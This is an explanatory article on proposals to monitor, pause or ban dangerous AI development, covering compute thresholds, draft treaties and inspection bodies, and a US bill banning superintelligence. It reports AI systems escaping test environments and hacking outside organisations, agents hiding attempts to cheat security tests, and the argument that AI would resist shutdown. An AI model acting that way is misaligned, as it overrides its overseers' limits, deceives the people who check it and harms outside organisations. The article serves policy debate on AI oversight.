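# Monitoring or banning dangerous AI development: proposals, enforcement and economic cost

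## What is being proposed, and what is it meant to prevent?

Proposals to monitor or ban dangerous AI development would have governments watch, limit or forbid the building of the most capable artificial intelligence. Computer scientists, lawyers and campaign groups have made such proposals for about twenty-five years, and members of the British Parliament and the US Congress have done so since September 2026. Most target either *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, or *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. Several leading companies say they intend to build superintelligence, and as of autumn 2026 no government had outlawed the attempt. Opponents argue that nobody could enforce a ban and that restraint would make countries poorer.

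### How developers make frontier AI

A frontier model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In a training run, thousands of chips process text, images and other data, compare the model's guesses with the actual data, and adjust the parameters to make the next guesses slightly better. After enough rounds, the model has abilities that no engineer wrote into it. Much of the argument about control depends on the fact that developers often find out what a model can do only by testing it afterwards.

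AI progress comes from more computation, better data and better algorithms, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of the main international survey of the evidence on the legal blog Inside Privacy. The unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, and the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025. People usually count AI chips in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, which can do at most about 10^15 operations per second at the low precision used in training. One H100 would need about 3,000 years for a run of 10^26 FLOP. Thirty thousand would need five or six weeks at full speed, but they never reach full speed, so in practice the run takes months.

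Most of the proposals regulate computing power, because ideas and data are easy to hide, while tens of thousands of chips fill a building and use a great deal of electricity. They set a *compute threshold*, a number of floating-point operations (FLOP) above which a training run needs a permit or is illegal. A fixed threshold lets more through each year, because algorithmic progress allows developers to reach the same ability with fewer FLOP. To address this, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) offers a draft treaty under which governments would meet at least once a year to review the threshold.

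### The harms

Most calls for an outright ban stem from the fear that humans will lose control of AI. James Barrat, a documentary film-maker, gave the usual argument in *What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Turns On Us?*, a Smithsonian magazine interview about the 2013 book *Our Final Invention*. Once machines do AI research better than people, he argued, they can improve themselves quickly. Even without malice, such a machine will tend to gather resources and avoid being switched off, because both help it achieve whatever goal it has.

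McGinnis (2010), in *Accelerating AI*, accepted that a machine indifferent to human welfare could do harm, but thought indifference much easier to fix than malevolence, since engineers can program a machine to weigh human values. This argument is weaker now because developers train frontier models rather than program them rule by rule, and the two sides dispute whether training can reliably instil values.

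In 2026, AI models got out of poorly secured test environments and broke into outside systems. About 400 scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, responded by calling for an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of incidents (bdnews24, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, 2026). Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign and attributes the incidents mainly to engineering failures. His explanation is compatible with the signatories' concern about containment, since the models escaped through weaknesses in badly built test environments.

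People can misuse AI systems that are not superintelligent. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* summarises the same international survey and lists malicious uses including crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical threats. Miotti cites 2023 testimony in which Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said he expected systems that enable biological weapons within two to three years. A law against superintelligence alone would not reduce the danger of misuse, which is one reason some drafts also regulate much smaller systems.

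Another feared harm is concentration of power. Whoever controlled a superintelligence might dominate everyone else, even if the system obeyed perfectly. PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, holds that no single company or country should control one. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a coalition statement endorsed by trade unions, church groups and consumer advocates, also warns against unaccountable power. Of the three harms, this is the one that poorly designed restrictions could make worse, by giving a few firms the only licences or letting one agency decide who may train models.

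### Four degrees of restraint

The mildest option is monitoring, in which a body collects information but forbids nothing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) describes an example already in operation, an international survey commissioned by the nations at the 2023 summit in Bletchley, England. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to its advisory panel. *The world needs a global AI observatory* (Mulgan, Malone and colleagues) proposed a standing international body, on the ground that governments know remarkably little about what is happening in AI. Countries can also monitor AI alone, within limits. Britain's AI Security Institute tests American models before release, but it depends on American consent. The Trump administration blocked that early access and lifted the block only in October 2026.

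Licensing requires developers to get permission in advance. PauseAI wants to require an international agency's approval for both large training runs and the release of the resulting models. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal from the Canadian think tank CIGI, sets requirements by risk. Low-risk AI would need no international rules, higher-risk AI would need a licence, and very high-risk AI could exist only inside a joint international laboratory. If the risk to humanity were extreme, nobody could develop the system until sufficient safeguards existed. A single country could also license AI on its own. A 2023 open letter from the youth group Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, asked the United States to adopt such policies.

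A pause is a temporary halt that ends on a set date or when a condition is met. PauseAI wants a pause to last until people know how to build the systems safely and can keep them under democratic control. The group thinks the United States, or even California alone, could start immediately, but it wants a treaty because it does not expect any country to hold back for long while others continue.

A ban has no set end. Miotti's draft treaty combines a ban with licensing. States would regulate systems trained with more than 10^21 FLOP and prohibit the development, possession and use of any above 10^24. The largest training runs of 2025 used a hundred times more compute than the upper limit, so a government adopting it today would outlaw systems already in use. Other drafts target superintelligence and leave existing systems alone, including Alex Sobel's bill in the British Parliament and the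 bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in the US Congress. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, has drafted an international agreement to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades.

A pause and a ban differ mainly in what happens by default, because a ban can also end. Miotti would let an international agency lift the prohibition on compelling evidence that people can build such systems safely. Training resumes after a six-month pause unless somebody acts, while a prohibition stays in place until somebody proves safety, which may never happen. PauseAI accepts this and says the halt should be permanent if the safety problem has no solution.

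Another proposal is to slow AI development. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for "pacing" it. Miotti replied in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that approaching superintelligence more slowly does nothing to reduce the danger of reaching it. Popular video makers backing Team Human's *#TeamHuman* petition ask for something between pacing and a ban, a global slowdown by international agreement.

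### From relinquishment to prohibition, 2000 to 2025

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made an early and much-discussed proposal to limit dangerous technologies in the *Wired* essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (Joy, 2000). The essay covered genetics, nanotechnology and robotics together. Joy argued that nuclear, biological and chemical weapons had come largely from government laboratories, whereas the new technologies came from companies, had obvious commercial uses, and might put mass destruction within reach of anyone with the knowledge. He considered leaving Earth and building technical shields, but found neither workable. He instead proposed "relinquishment", or limiting development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

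Joy's precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally. These weapons took enormous effort to create but would be easy to copy, so making them would have armed America's enemies. Joy called verification "a difficult problem, but not an unsolvable one" and wanted inspection of facilities and computer networks, new protections for trade secrets, and an ethical oath for scientists with a duty to blow the whistle. The essay drew replies but led to no law. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, argued that the technologies were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight rather than relinquishment. A transhumanist reply, *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, dismissed global relinquishment as "obviously unrealistic".

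Ten years later John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, gave reasons for that dismissal. If the United States alone gave up AI, he argued, hostile states would have more reason to pursue it. A treaty would face the obstacles that nuclear disarmament faced with Iran and North Korea, and worse ones, because a bomb needs heavy infrastructure while strong AI (a machine with general human reasoning ability) could be developed in many ways. In his view the oath would fail too, because many scientists would reject Joy's forecast, governments would not let their scientists keep such a promise, and researchers cannot tell in advance which discovery will matter. McGinnis wanted the government to fund "friendly AI", meaning AI that will not decide by itself to harm people, through peer-reviewed grants that start small. *Accelerate Rather than Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, a later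 Law & Liberty essay, supports the same cause and also proposes green cards for foreign computer scientists.

In a 2013 interview, Barrat proposed a partnership to bring AI makers together on security, "something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, but in partnership with corporations". The agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities. Barrat also wanted a counterpart to the Asilomar conference of the 1970s, for which geneticists suspended some of their experiments until they had agreed on safety rules. In spring 2023, three of OpenAI's founders proposed an "IAEA" for superintelligence, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres backed the idea. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the 2023 proposal but predicts a looser arrangement of several overlapping institutions instead of a single agency.

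The best-known request, Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (22 March 2023), asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange one quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, subject to independent audit. The letter eventually had 31,810 signatures, including those of Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio. It did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". PauseAI later defined it as having more than 10^12 parameters, using more than 10^25 FLOP in training, or being expected to exceed GPT-4's abilities.

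No pause followed the letter. Six months later, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that AI development was still moving quickly, but credited the letter with making it normal to voice deep fears about AI. Britain held the Bletchley summit that autumn. The letter's influence on the summit is hard to establish, because OpenAI's founders were also calling for international oversight in the same months.

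On 22 October 2025 the institute tried again with a much shorter text and a different target. Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls only for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists an unusual range of signatories, including Hinton, Bengio, the Trump ally Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, five Nobel laureates and Prince Harry. One online count showed 71,390 signatures, and a later one showed 134,015.

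Signers disagreed about what the statement meant. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The text calls for a prohibition that would be lifted on two conditions, scientific consensus and strong public support, but nobody has said who would certify the consensus or how strong the support must be. The institute's own US poll found 64 per cent against developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 per cent in favour of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, used the second figure to claim that 95 per cent of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence, which overstates the result. Within a year, the Sobel and Sanders-Casar bills brought the demand to two legislatures.

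### Two objections

McGinnis argued that a ban could not be enforced because "artificial intelligence research can be done in a garage." A government cannot inspect every garage, even its own citizens', and the rewards for cheating are large. The states least inclined to comply would gain most, so a ban would end up "empowering the worst nations on earth". Advocates think McGinnis was wrong mainly because frontier training, on the scale of 10^26 FLOP, can no longer be done in a garage. But his objection may still hold in the future, since PauseAI itself expects that somebody will one day be able to train a potentially superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on home equipment. PauseAI therefore suggests considering limits on publishing new algorithms and on improving hardware.

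The other objection is that people would lose the benefits of AI. McGinnis feared that false perceptions of risk would delay or prevent a "cascade of benefits", including AI's help in spotting other dangers before they arrive. A critic's draft book chapter, *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI*, allows precautionary restraint mainly where harm is highly probable, immediate, irreversible or catastrophic, and accuses some advocates of exaggerating. Barrat, on the other side of the debate, also saw great economic value in AI, describing human-level intelligence at the price of a computer as the hottest commodity in history. A country that obeyed a ban would give up the same profits that would tempt people to evade it.

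Advocates answer that they want to keep the useful part of AI. The 2025 statement praises AI tools for health and prosperity, and Miotti calls AI in general vital for defence, science and competitiveness. How well this answers the objection depends on what the law prohibits. A cap at 10^24 FLOP would take away systems that people already use at work. A prohibition on superintelligence alone would give up gains that nobody has had yet, so their size is unknown.

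## How would an international monitoring body work?

Licences, pauses and bans all need somebody to check what developers are doing, and rival governments will not rely on each other's assurances. Designs for an international monitoring body differ in what its staff may see, what they may decide, and what happens to those who break the rules.

| Design | Staff may see | Staff may decide | After a breach |
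|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Published research, and whatever governments and companies volunteer | What goes into their reports | Nothing |
| Certifier of national regulators | Each country's rules and its regulator's work | Whether a country meets the standard | Other countries refuse its AI-dependent goods |
| Inspectorate | Data centres, chip registers, training code and data | Whether a large training run may start | Loss of chips, sanctions, in the last resort military strikes |
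| Joint project | The project's own laboratory | What to build and who shares the benefits | Expulsion, plus whatever penalties protect a monopoly |

Governments have already set up a scientific panel at the UN, probably because doing so requires them to give up almost nothing. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel's members say that policymakers need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. A panel can review evidence quickly, but it cannot force companies to provide it.

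*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that states create an International AI Organization to certify whole jurisdictions, not firms or AI projects. Each country would keep its own regulator, and the organisation would judge whether the country met international standards. Member states could ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified countries, so a government that let its developers ignore the standards would face complaints from its own exporters. Companies would probably tolerate this better than foreign inspectors. But a body that examines regulators would see little of what they miss or hide, so it could easily overlook a secret project run by the government itself. The scheme also excludes military AI, and customs officers would struggle to tell which AI system had helped to design an imported product.

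Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed the strictest kind of joint project in 2023, a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Pooling chips and researchers would end the race among the members, but they would still need inspectors to check that nobody else was building the same thing. An international team would also start out knowing no more than a company does about how to *align* an advanced AI, that is, how to make its goals match human values.

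### Two drafts of an inspectorate

Two related draft agreements describe an international inspection body article by article. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and it appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026 (Scher and colleagues). *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI. The two differ sharply over who holds power, but much of their wording is identical, including a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP and a requirement to keep all but small clusters of AI chips in declared buildings.

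Both drafts define superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody can test for that before building the system, so the drafts presume that any unauthorised development above their limits is an attempt at superintelligence.

Article III of the treaty proposed in *If Anyone Builds It* would set up a body that follows the usual pattern of an international organisation. All member states would sit in a Conference of the Parties, with one vote each, which would meet at least once a year to set policy and the budget. A 15-seat Executive Council would supervise the work. It would include the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten members elected by the conference for two-year terms. A Technical Secretariat under a Director-General would do the daily work of tracking chips, checking how their owners use them and policing research.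 Eight votes on the council would be enough to send inspectors to a suspected site. The permanent members would have no veto, so an inspection could go ahead even if all five voted against it.

Scher and colleagues propose an Executive Council without a conference of parties. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, which would make every decision by consensus. Either could veto any decision by the staff, called the Coalition Technical Body. Other countries could join discussions by invitation, suggest amendments, and attend a review conference every three years, but they would not vote. The two council members would also pay the regular budget.

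Under the book's treaty, a French company that wanted to train a medium-sized model, between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, would send its code to the agency. It could go ahead if the agency did not reply within thirty days, though the agency could ask for more time. The agency would keep what it learned confidential unless it found a violation. Under the Scher agreement, the company would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site at its data centre, and either could refuse. The Coalition Technical Body would pass what it learned about the run to the American and Chinese governments.

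Scher and colleagues justify the two-member council by the distribution of AI talent and chips. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but other countries remained free to continue, the next country would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Both must therefore join, and together they could bring in nearly every other country by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, or by imposing sanctions. A small council can also change the rules quickly. In an emergency, the Director-General could immediately tighten a compute threshold for thirty days, after which the change would lapse unless both members approved it.

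The drawback is that countries vital to the scheme get no vote. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced ones. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without formally joining, as it does for its nuclear plants under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

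### From suspicion to response

The Scher agreement leaves most detection to national intelligence services. Japanese analysts might notice, for example, that a disused aluminium smelter in Brazil is drawing far more electricity than it should. The agreement also relies on insiders, so member states would have to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and any contract that forbade an employee to report a violation would be void.

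Japan would notify Brazil, the Director-General and the council. Brazil would have 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain the smelter. If Japan did not want to wait for the explanation, or was not satisfied by it, it could request a *challenge inspection*, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Once the United States and China had both agreed, Brazil would have to open the site within 24 hours, and in the meantime foreign officials could search vehicles leaving it. Brazil and Japan would both have to approve the inspectors. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

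If the council found a violation, it could impose extra monitoring, make Brazil give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions" such as sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. A member state with credible evidence could take such action without asking the council. Except in an emergency, it would first have to try sanctions and similar measures. It would also have to publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions on which it would stop. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review the action afterwards.

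This is fast by diplomatic standards, but whether it is fast enough depends on the size of the training run. According to the paper's calculations, 10,000 H100-equivalents could pass the forbidden threshold in 1.2 days, long before Brazil had to provide an explanation. But a model trained with that much computation would be far behind the frontier. At the same rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take those chips almost four months, which is ample time for an inspection.

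If the smelter were in China, the procedure would stop at the council. A challenge inspection needs consensus, so China or the United States could block one on its own soil. The same rule covers all the council's active decisions, so the council could not find either country in violation, or condemn an unjustified American strike, without the accused country's agreement. Each would rely instead on its own spies, unfiltered information from the Coalition Technical Body, inspectors stationed at declared sites, and the threat of protective action. This is closer to the Cold War missile treaties, under which each side checked on the other, than to the nuclear inspectorate. The book's treaty has no such gap, but it asks the two strongest powers to let eight other governments order inspectors into their data centres.

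### How the restrictions could end, and how they could begin

The Scher agreement has no end date. The proposal suggests that leaders might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had spent years solving problems and agreed that their methods worked, strong controls on misuse were in place, and a globally monitored project existed to develop AI cautiously. Governments could add other conditions, such as a plan for mass unemployment. None of these tests appears in the articles themselves. Any amendment needs only the consensus of the council, so the United States and China could together abolish the limits on a day's notice without other members' agreement, and either could keep them in place indefinitely. The difficulty of amendment is meant to protect the rules from short-term pressure to relax them. It does so when only one of the two governments is under pressure, but they could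 still agree to relax the rules together.

Smaller exceptions would be easier to make. The Director-General could authorise larger training runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars, unless a council member objected. A country could leave after a year's notice, but during that year it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters. It could still face protective action if it pursued superintelligence after leaving.

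Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt all this at once. They sketch a sequence, which they call a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation, that begins with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders. The declaration would include a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. Both countries would start tracking chips, then set up secure channels between senior officials, warn each other of large training runs, and exchange confidential yearly lists of their most consequential systems. The lists would include the locations of data centres but not the models or algorithms. The full agreement would come only after negotiated limits and joint trials of verification methods. The world would use the time gained to solve alignment and the social problems, and would eventually build superintelligence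 safely.

A footnote to the book's treaty opposes this kind of gradualism on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer before it is too late. Scher and colleagues partly agree, since they argue elsewhere in their report that delay spreads chips more widely and makes monitoring harder. MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language account of the agreement, defends the staged route because political will often appears suddenly, for instance after a crisis or a near miss. If so, the early stages are useful mainly as preparation, because governments that already know where the chips are and how to check them could agree to the later stages quickly.

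### Drawbacks, and the charge of authoritarianism

Scher and colleagues list the drawbacks of their plan. The world would go without useful AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, industry and financial markets would lose money, and verification might leak secrets. They also concede that the agreement could enable authoritarian rule in some ways. It may still fail if a member state hides a project or a country outside the agreement builds one. Leaders who suspected this might have to choose between trusting the agreement and abandoning it to build superintelligence first.

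The agreement is open to the charge of authoritarianism because it would gather AI chips into a limited number of monitored sites, let officials inspect private companies' code and data, and track what researchers do and where they work. Its proponents reply that the present course is worse. They say a private company would probably build superintelligence first, with little public oversight, and that between one and ten people might control the system if it obeyed. They add that governments already have similar powers. The United States, for example, runs extensive surveillance, including of Americans, and restricts the publication of nuclear research. They also argue that shared international control, narrow powers and transparency would limit abuse.

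The comparison with the present course works only if somebody can control a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think nobody is on track to do so, and if they are right, the handful of owners would die with everyone else rather than become dictators. This part of the reply is therefore for readers who reject the main reason for the agreement. It is a reasonable fallback because it gives people who expect alignment to be easy a reason to want a halt too. It is much weaker for people who expect superintelligence to take decades, since the monitoring would start immediately and the benefit might be a long way off.

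The precedents do not help much. The American government already spies on Americans, but that is little reassurance about letting it monitor more.

The articles limit the promised safeguards. Two governments would control the body, and one of them is a one-party state. Transparency would mostly benefit these governments, because the Coalition Technical Body would have to give them all its information but would publish details of its model tests only if the Director-General thought that this might reduce the risk of extinction. If a Chinese engineer reported a secret Chinese project and suffered for it, other countries would have to offer asylum, but China could veto any finding against itself. A researcher whose work the body prohibited could ask its staff to change the boundary of what is prohibited, but could not appeal to an independent international tribunal.

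The claim that the body would have only narrow powers holds up better, at least at first. Scher and colleagues count about 5,000 researchers at the leading AI companies. A chip cluster large enough to need monitoring, above 16 H100s, cost around $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own one. But they cite an estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. If the ban on research failed, the monitoring threshold would have to fall at the same rate to give the same protection. MIRI puts one H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the threshold would reach a single home computer in about three and a half to four and a half years. Scher and colleagues consider monitoring home computers morally undesirable and doubt that it is feasible.

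People who object to the research restrictions on grounds of liberty should also consider that those restrictions, described in the proposal as normally a bad idea, would keep inspectors away from everyone else's machines. Still, the monitoring body would not be safe merely because an unrestrained race also risks tyranny. A wider council and an independent appeals process would answer much of the objection to the body, but would make the agreement less attractive to the two governments it most needs.

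### What exists in December 2026

No existing international AI body can enter a data centre without permission. The closest thing to a world authority is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. According to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*, the UN created the panel in 2025, chose its members in February 2026, and gave it a mandate to advance scientific understanding and inform UN deliberations. Its members talk about the danger differently. Joelle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful", while the co-chair Yoshua Bengio asked for a calm global discussion that included how severe the risks might be. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who once negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, argued that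 such panels need both political legitimacy and scientific independence, and lose their authority if they cannot balance the two.

After AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the online platform Hugging Face, the panel published a brief on the incident in September 2026. The panel could report on the incident but could not order OpenAI to change anything. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, the brief found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that some had hidden their attempts to cheat on security tests. The panel concluded that the traditional model of safeguards was unravelling. On the day of the brief, 22 countries adopted a declaration that pointed to the need for an independent supervisory body, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres drew attention to the call to explore an institution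 that could set standards and enable verification.

The UN has also set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and scheduled its first session for Geneva in July 2026, days after the panel's preliminary report. The Dialogue is a forum for discussion. It has no inspectors and cannot make binding rules.

National AI safety institutes know far more than the UN about unreleased models, because some companies let them test models before launch. In November 2024, nine countries and the EU linked their institutes in a network to share testing methods and run joint exercises. China was not included. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". The network cannot compel a company or a government to give access to models, as Britain found when the US government blocked its early testing.

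Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed the founding agreement of China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The agreement has since reached 38 signatories. China ratified it first, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*, and it took effect for Russia on 26 November.

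WAICO's stated aims include safe AI, but its tasks are those of a development agency. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* lists exchanging expertise and technology, coordinating national strategies, running joint research and education projects, and bringing AI into industry and medicine. None of these tasks involves inspections or limiting AI training. WAICO's departments are still open to negotiation, and at the first summit, in Beijing, Iran's delegates proposed one for AI ethics (Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*).

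No G7 or EU country was among Waico's first signatories. *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*, a commentary in Singapore's *Business Times*, warns Western readers against dismissing the organisation as theatre, because it can shape how the world uses AI without any formal authority. That may be true of standards and exports, but such influence would not help anyone find a hidden training run. The United States and China, which Scher and colleagues would put in charge, share no membership in a body that can inspect either country's AI development. In September 2026 they announced a bilateral dialogue on AI, which corresponds to an early step on the staged route.

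## What would a legal ban forbid?

A country can outlaw AI development on its own territory without waiting for a treaty. The furthest-reaching attempt so far is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced on 3 September 2026 and introduced on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence, ban any system that shows certain warning signs, and halt the development of large models until a new government department is ready to regulate them. The ban on systems that show warning signs would probably affect existing AI the most, although the headlines focused on superintelligence.

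### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the two-part definition of superintelligence in Sanders and Casar's bill. A system qualifies if it outperforms humans in most cognitive domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The second part closely resembles the definition in the MIRI drafts and is just as hard to test in advance. The MIRI drafts rely on compute limits instead, while the bill relies on a list of warning signs called "superintelligence precursor characteristics".

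Under the bill proposed by Sanders and Casar, a precursor is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine. The bill lists six, and any one of them makes a system illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy, even inside the company that built it. They include the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and the ability to get around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying one's own functions. These all concern what a system can do, so it makes no difference whether the system is aware of itself, which some other laws address.

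The pause would cover "advanced AI", defined as systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. Ten thousand H100s at full speed would reach that figure in about twelve days. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. With no fixed end date, its length would depend on who held power. A president who disliked the pause could fill the posts quickly and issue minimal rules, while a Senate that refused to confirm a secretary could prolong it for years.

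After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would submit a plan before development and seek final approval before releasing the system publicly. The department would take advice from a board of experts, monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle, and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands.

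This last duty is hard to reconcile with the ban on possession. A company that tested its new model and found a precursor would already possess an illegal system, so supervised removal makes sense only if the company can report the finding without facing prosecution. Unless the law explicitly protects such reports, developers would have a reason not to test for precursors.

Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as legal action to permanently dissolve a company and cancel its charter. Reason objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, people are reckless when they knowingly ignore a serious risk. Every frontier developer knows that its next model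 may be better at AI research or hacking than the last, so a prosecutor could argue that merely continuing to train was reckless.

Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, compares the 20-year maximum sentence with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Those penalties are harsher. Since 2004, federal law has set a minimum of 25 years for making or possessing an atomic weapon without authority.

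### The stated grounds, and the bill's prospects

The sponsors base their case on the security incidents of summer 2026 and on promises that companies had made before them. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Sanders' office, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breakout that led to the Hugging Face attack. MeriTalk reports that OpenAI later admitted its agents had reached four other services too. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, and Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company after a configuration mistake gave it internet access.

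OpenAI and Meta had each promised to stop development if a system became too dangerous to operate safely, and Anthropic had promised to pause scaling or delay deployment if its safeguards did not keep up with its models. Sanders's office says that none of them has taken meaningful steps to back up these promises. But the promises were conditional, and each company could decide for itself whether the condition had been met. The best argument for a law is that it would give that decision to somebody else. The incidents support mandatory containment rules and perhaps the pause, but they are weaker evidence for a permanent ban on superintelligence, because the models involved were ordinary products or prototypes in badly secured tests.

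Some employees at leading AI companies endorsed the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that also worries about superintelligence, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach". On the day of the announcement, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, called a ban on AI advances "a profound mistake", mainly because of the benefits Americans would lose (ITIF, 2026).

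The bill, numbered S. 5493 in the Senate, has not become law and was unlikely to pass from the start in a Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse when that Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it before then. Casar is already planning a successor. In an interview released on 11 November, he proposed a "skinny bill" against *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems, and suggested that some Republicans might support it. Such a bill would keep the most concrete of the precursors and drop the broad definition of superintelligence. But according to Reason, "recursive self-improvement" appears only once in the present bill, without a definition, so the sponsors would still have to write one.

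### How much of today's AI would the Act outlaw?

The summary of 3 September covered any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. According to Roll Call, "superintelligence" generally means something beyond *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which would equal human reasoning. Because the summary included systems that only match humans, it counted AGI as superintelligence.

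A ban's scope also depends on which humans a model is compared with. Suppose a regulator tested a model on a hundred mental tasks and found that it beat the average adult at 80 of them, the average professional at 40, and the best living specialist at 10. The model would be a superintelligence if the law meant the average adult, but not if it meant professionals or specialists. The strongest models of late 2026 almost certainly outperform the average adult at most tasks people do at a keyboard, such as drafting, translating, programming and answering exam questions. Under the September summary, a prosecutor could reasonably have called them superintelligent, and the clause about easy modification would also have covered weaker models that users can retrain at home.

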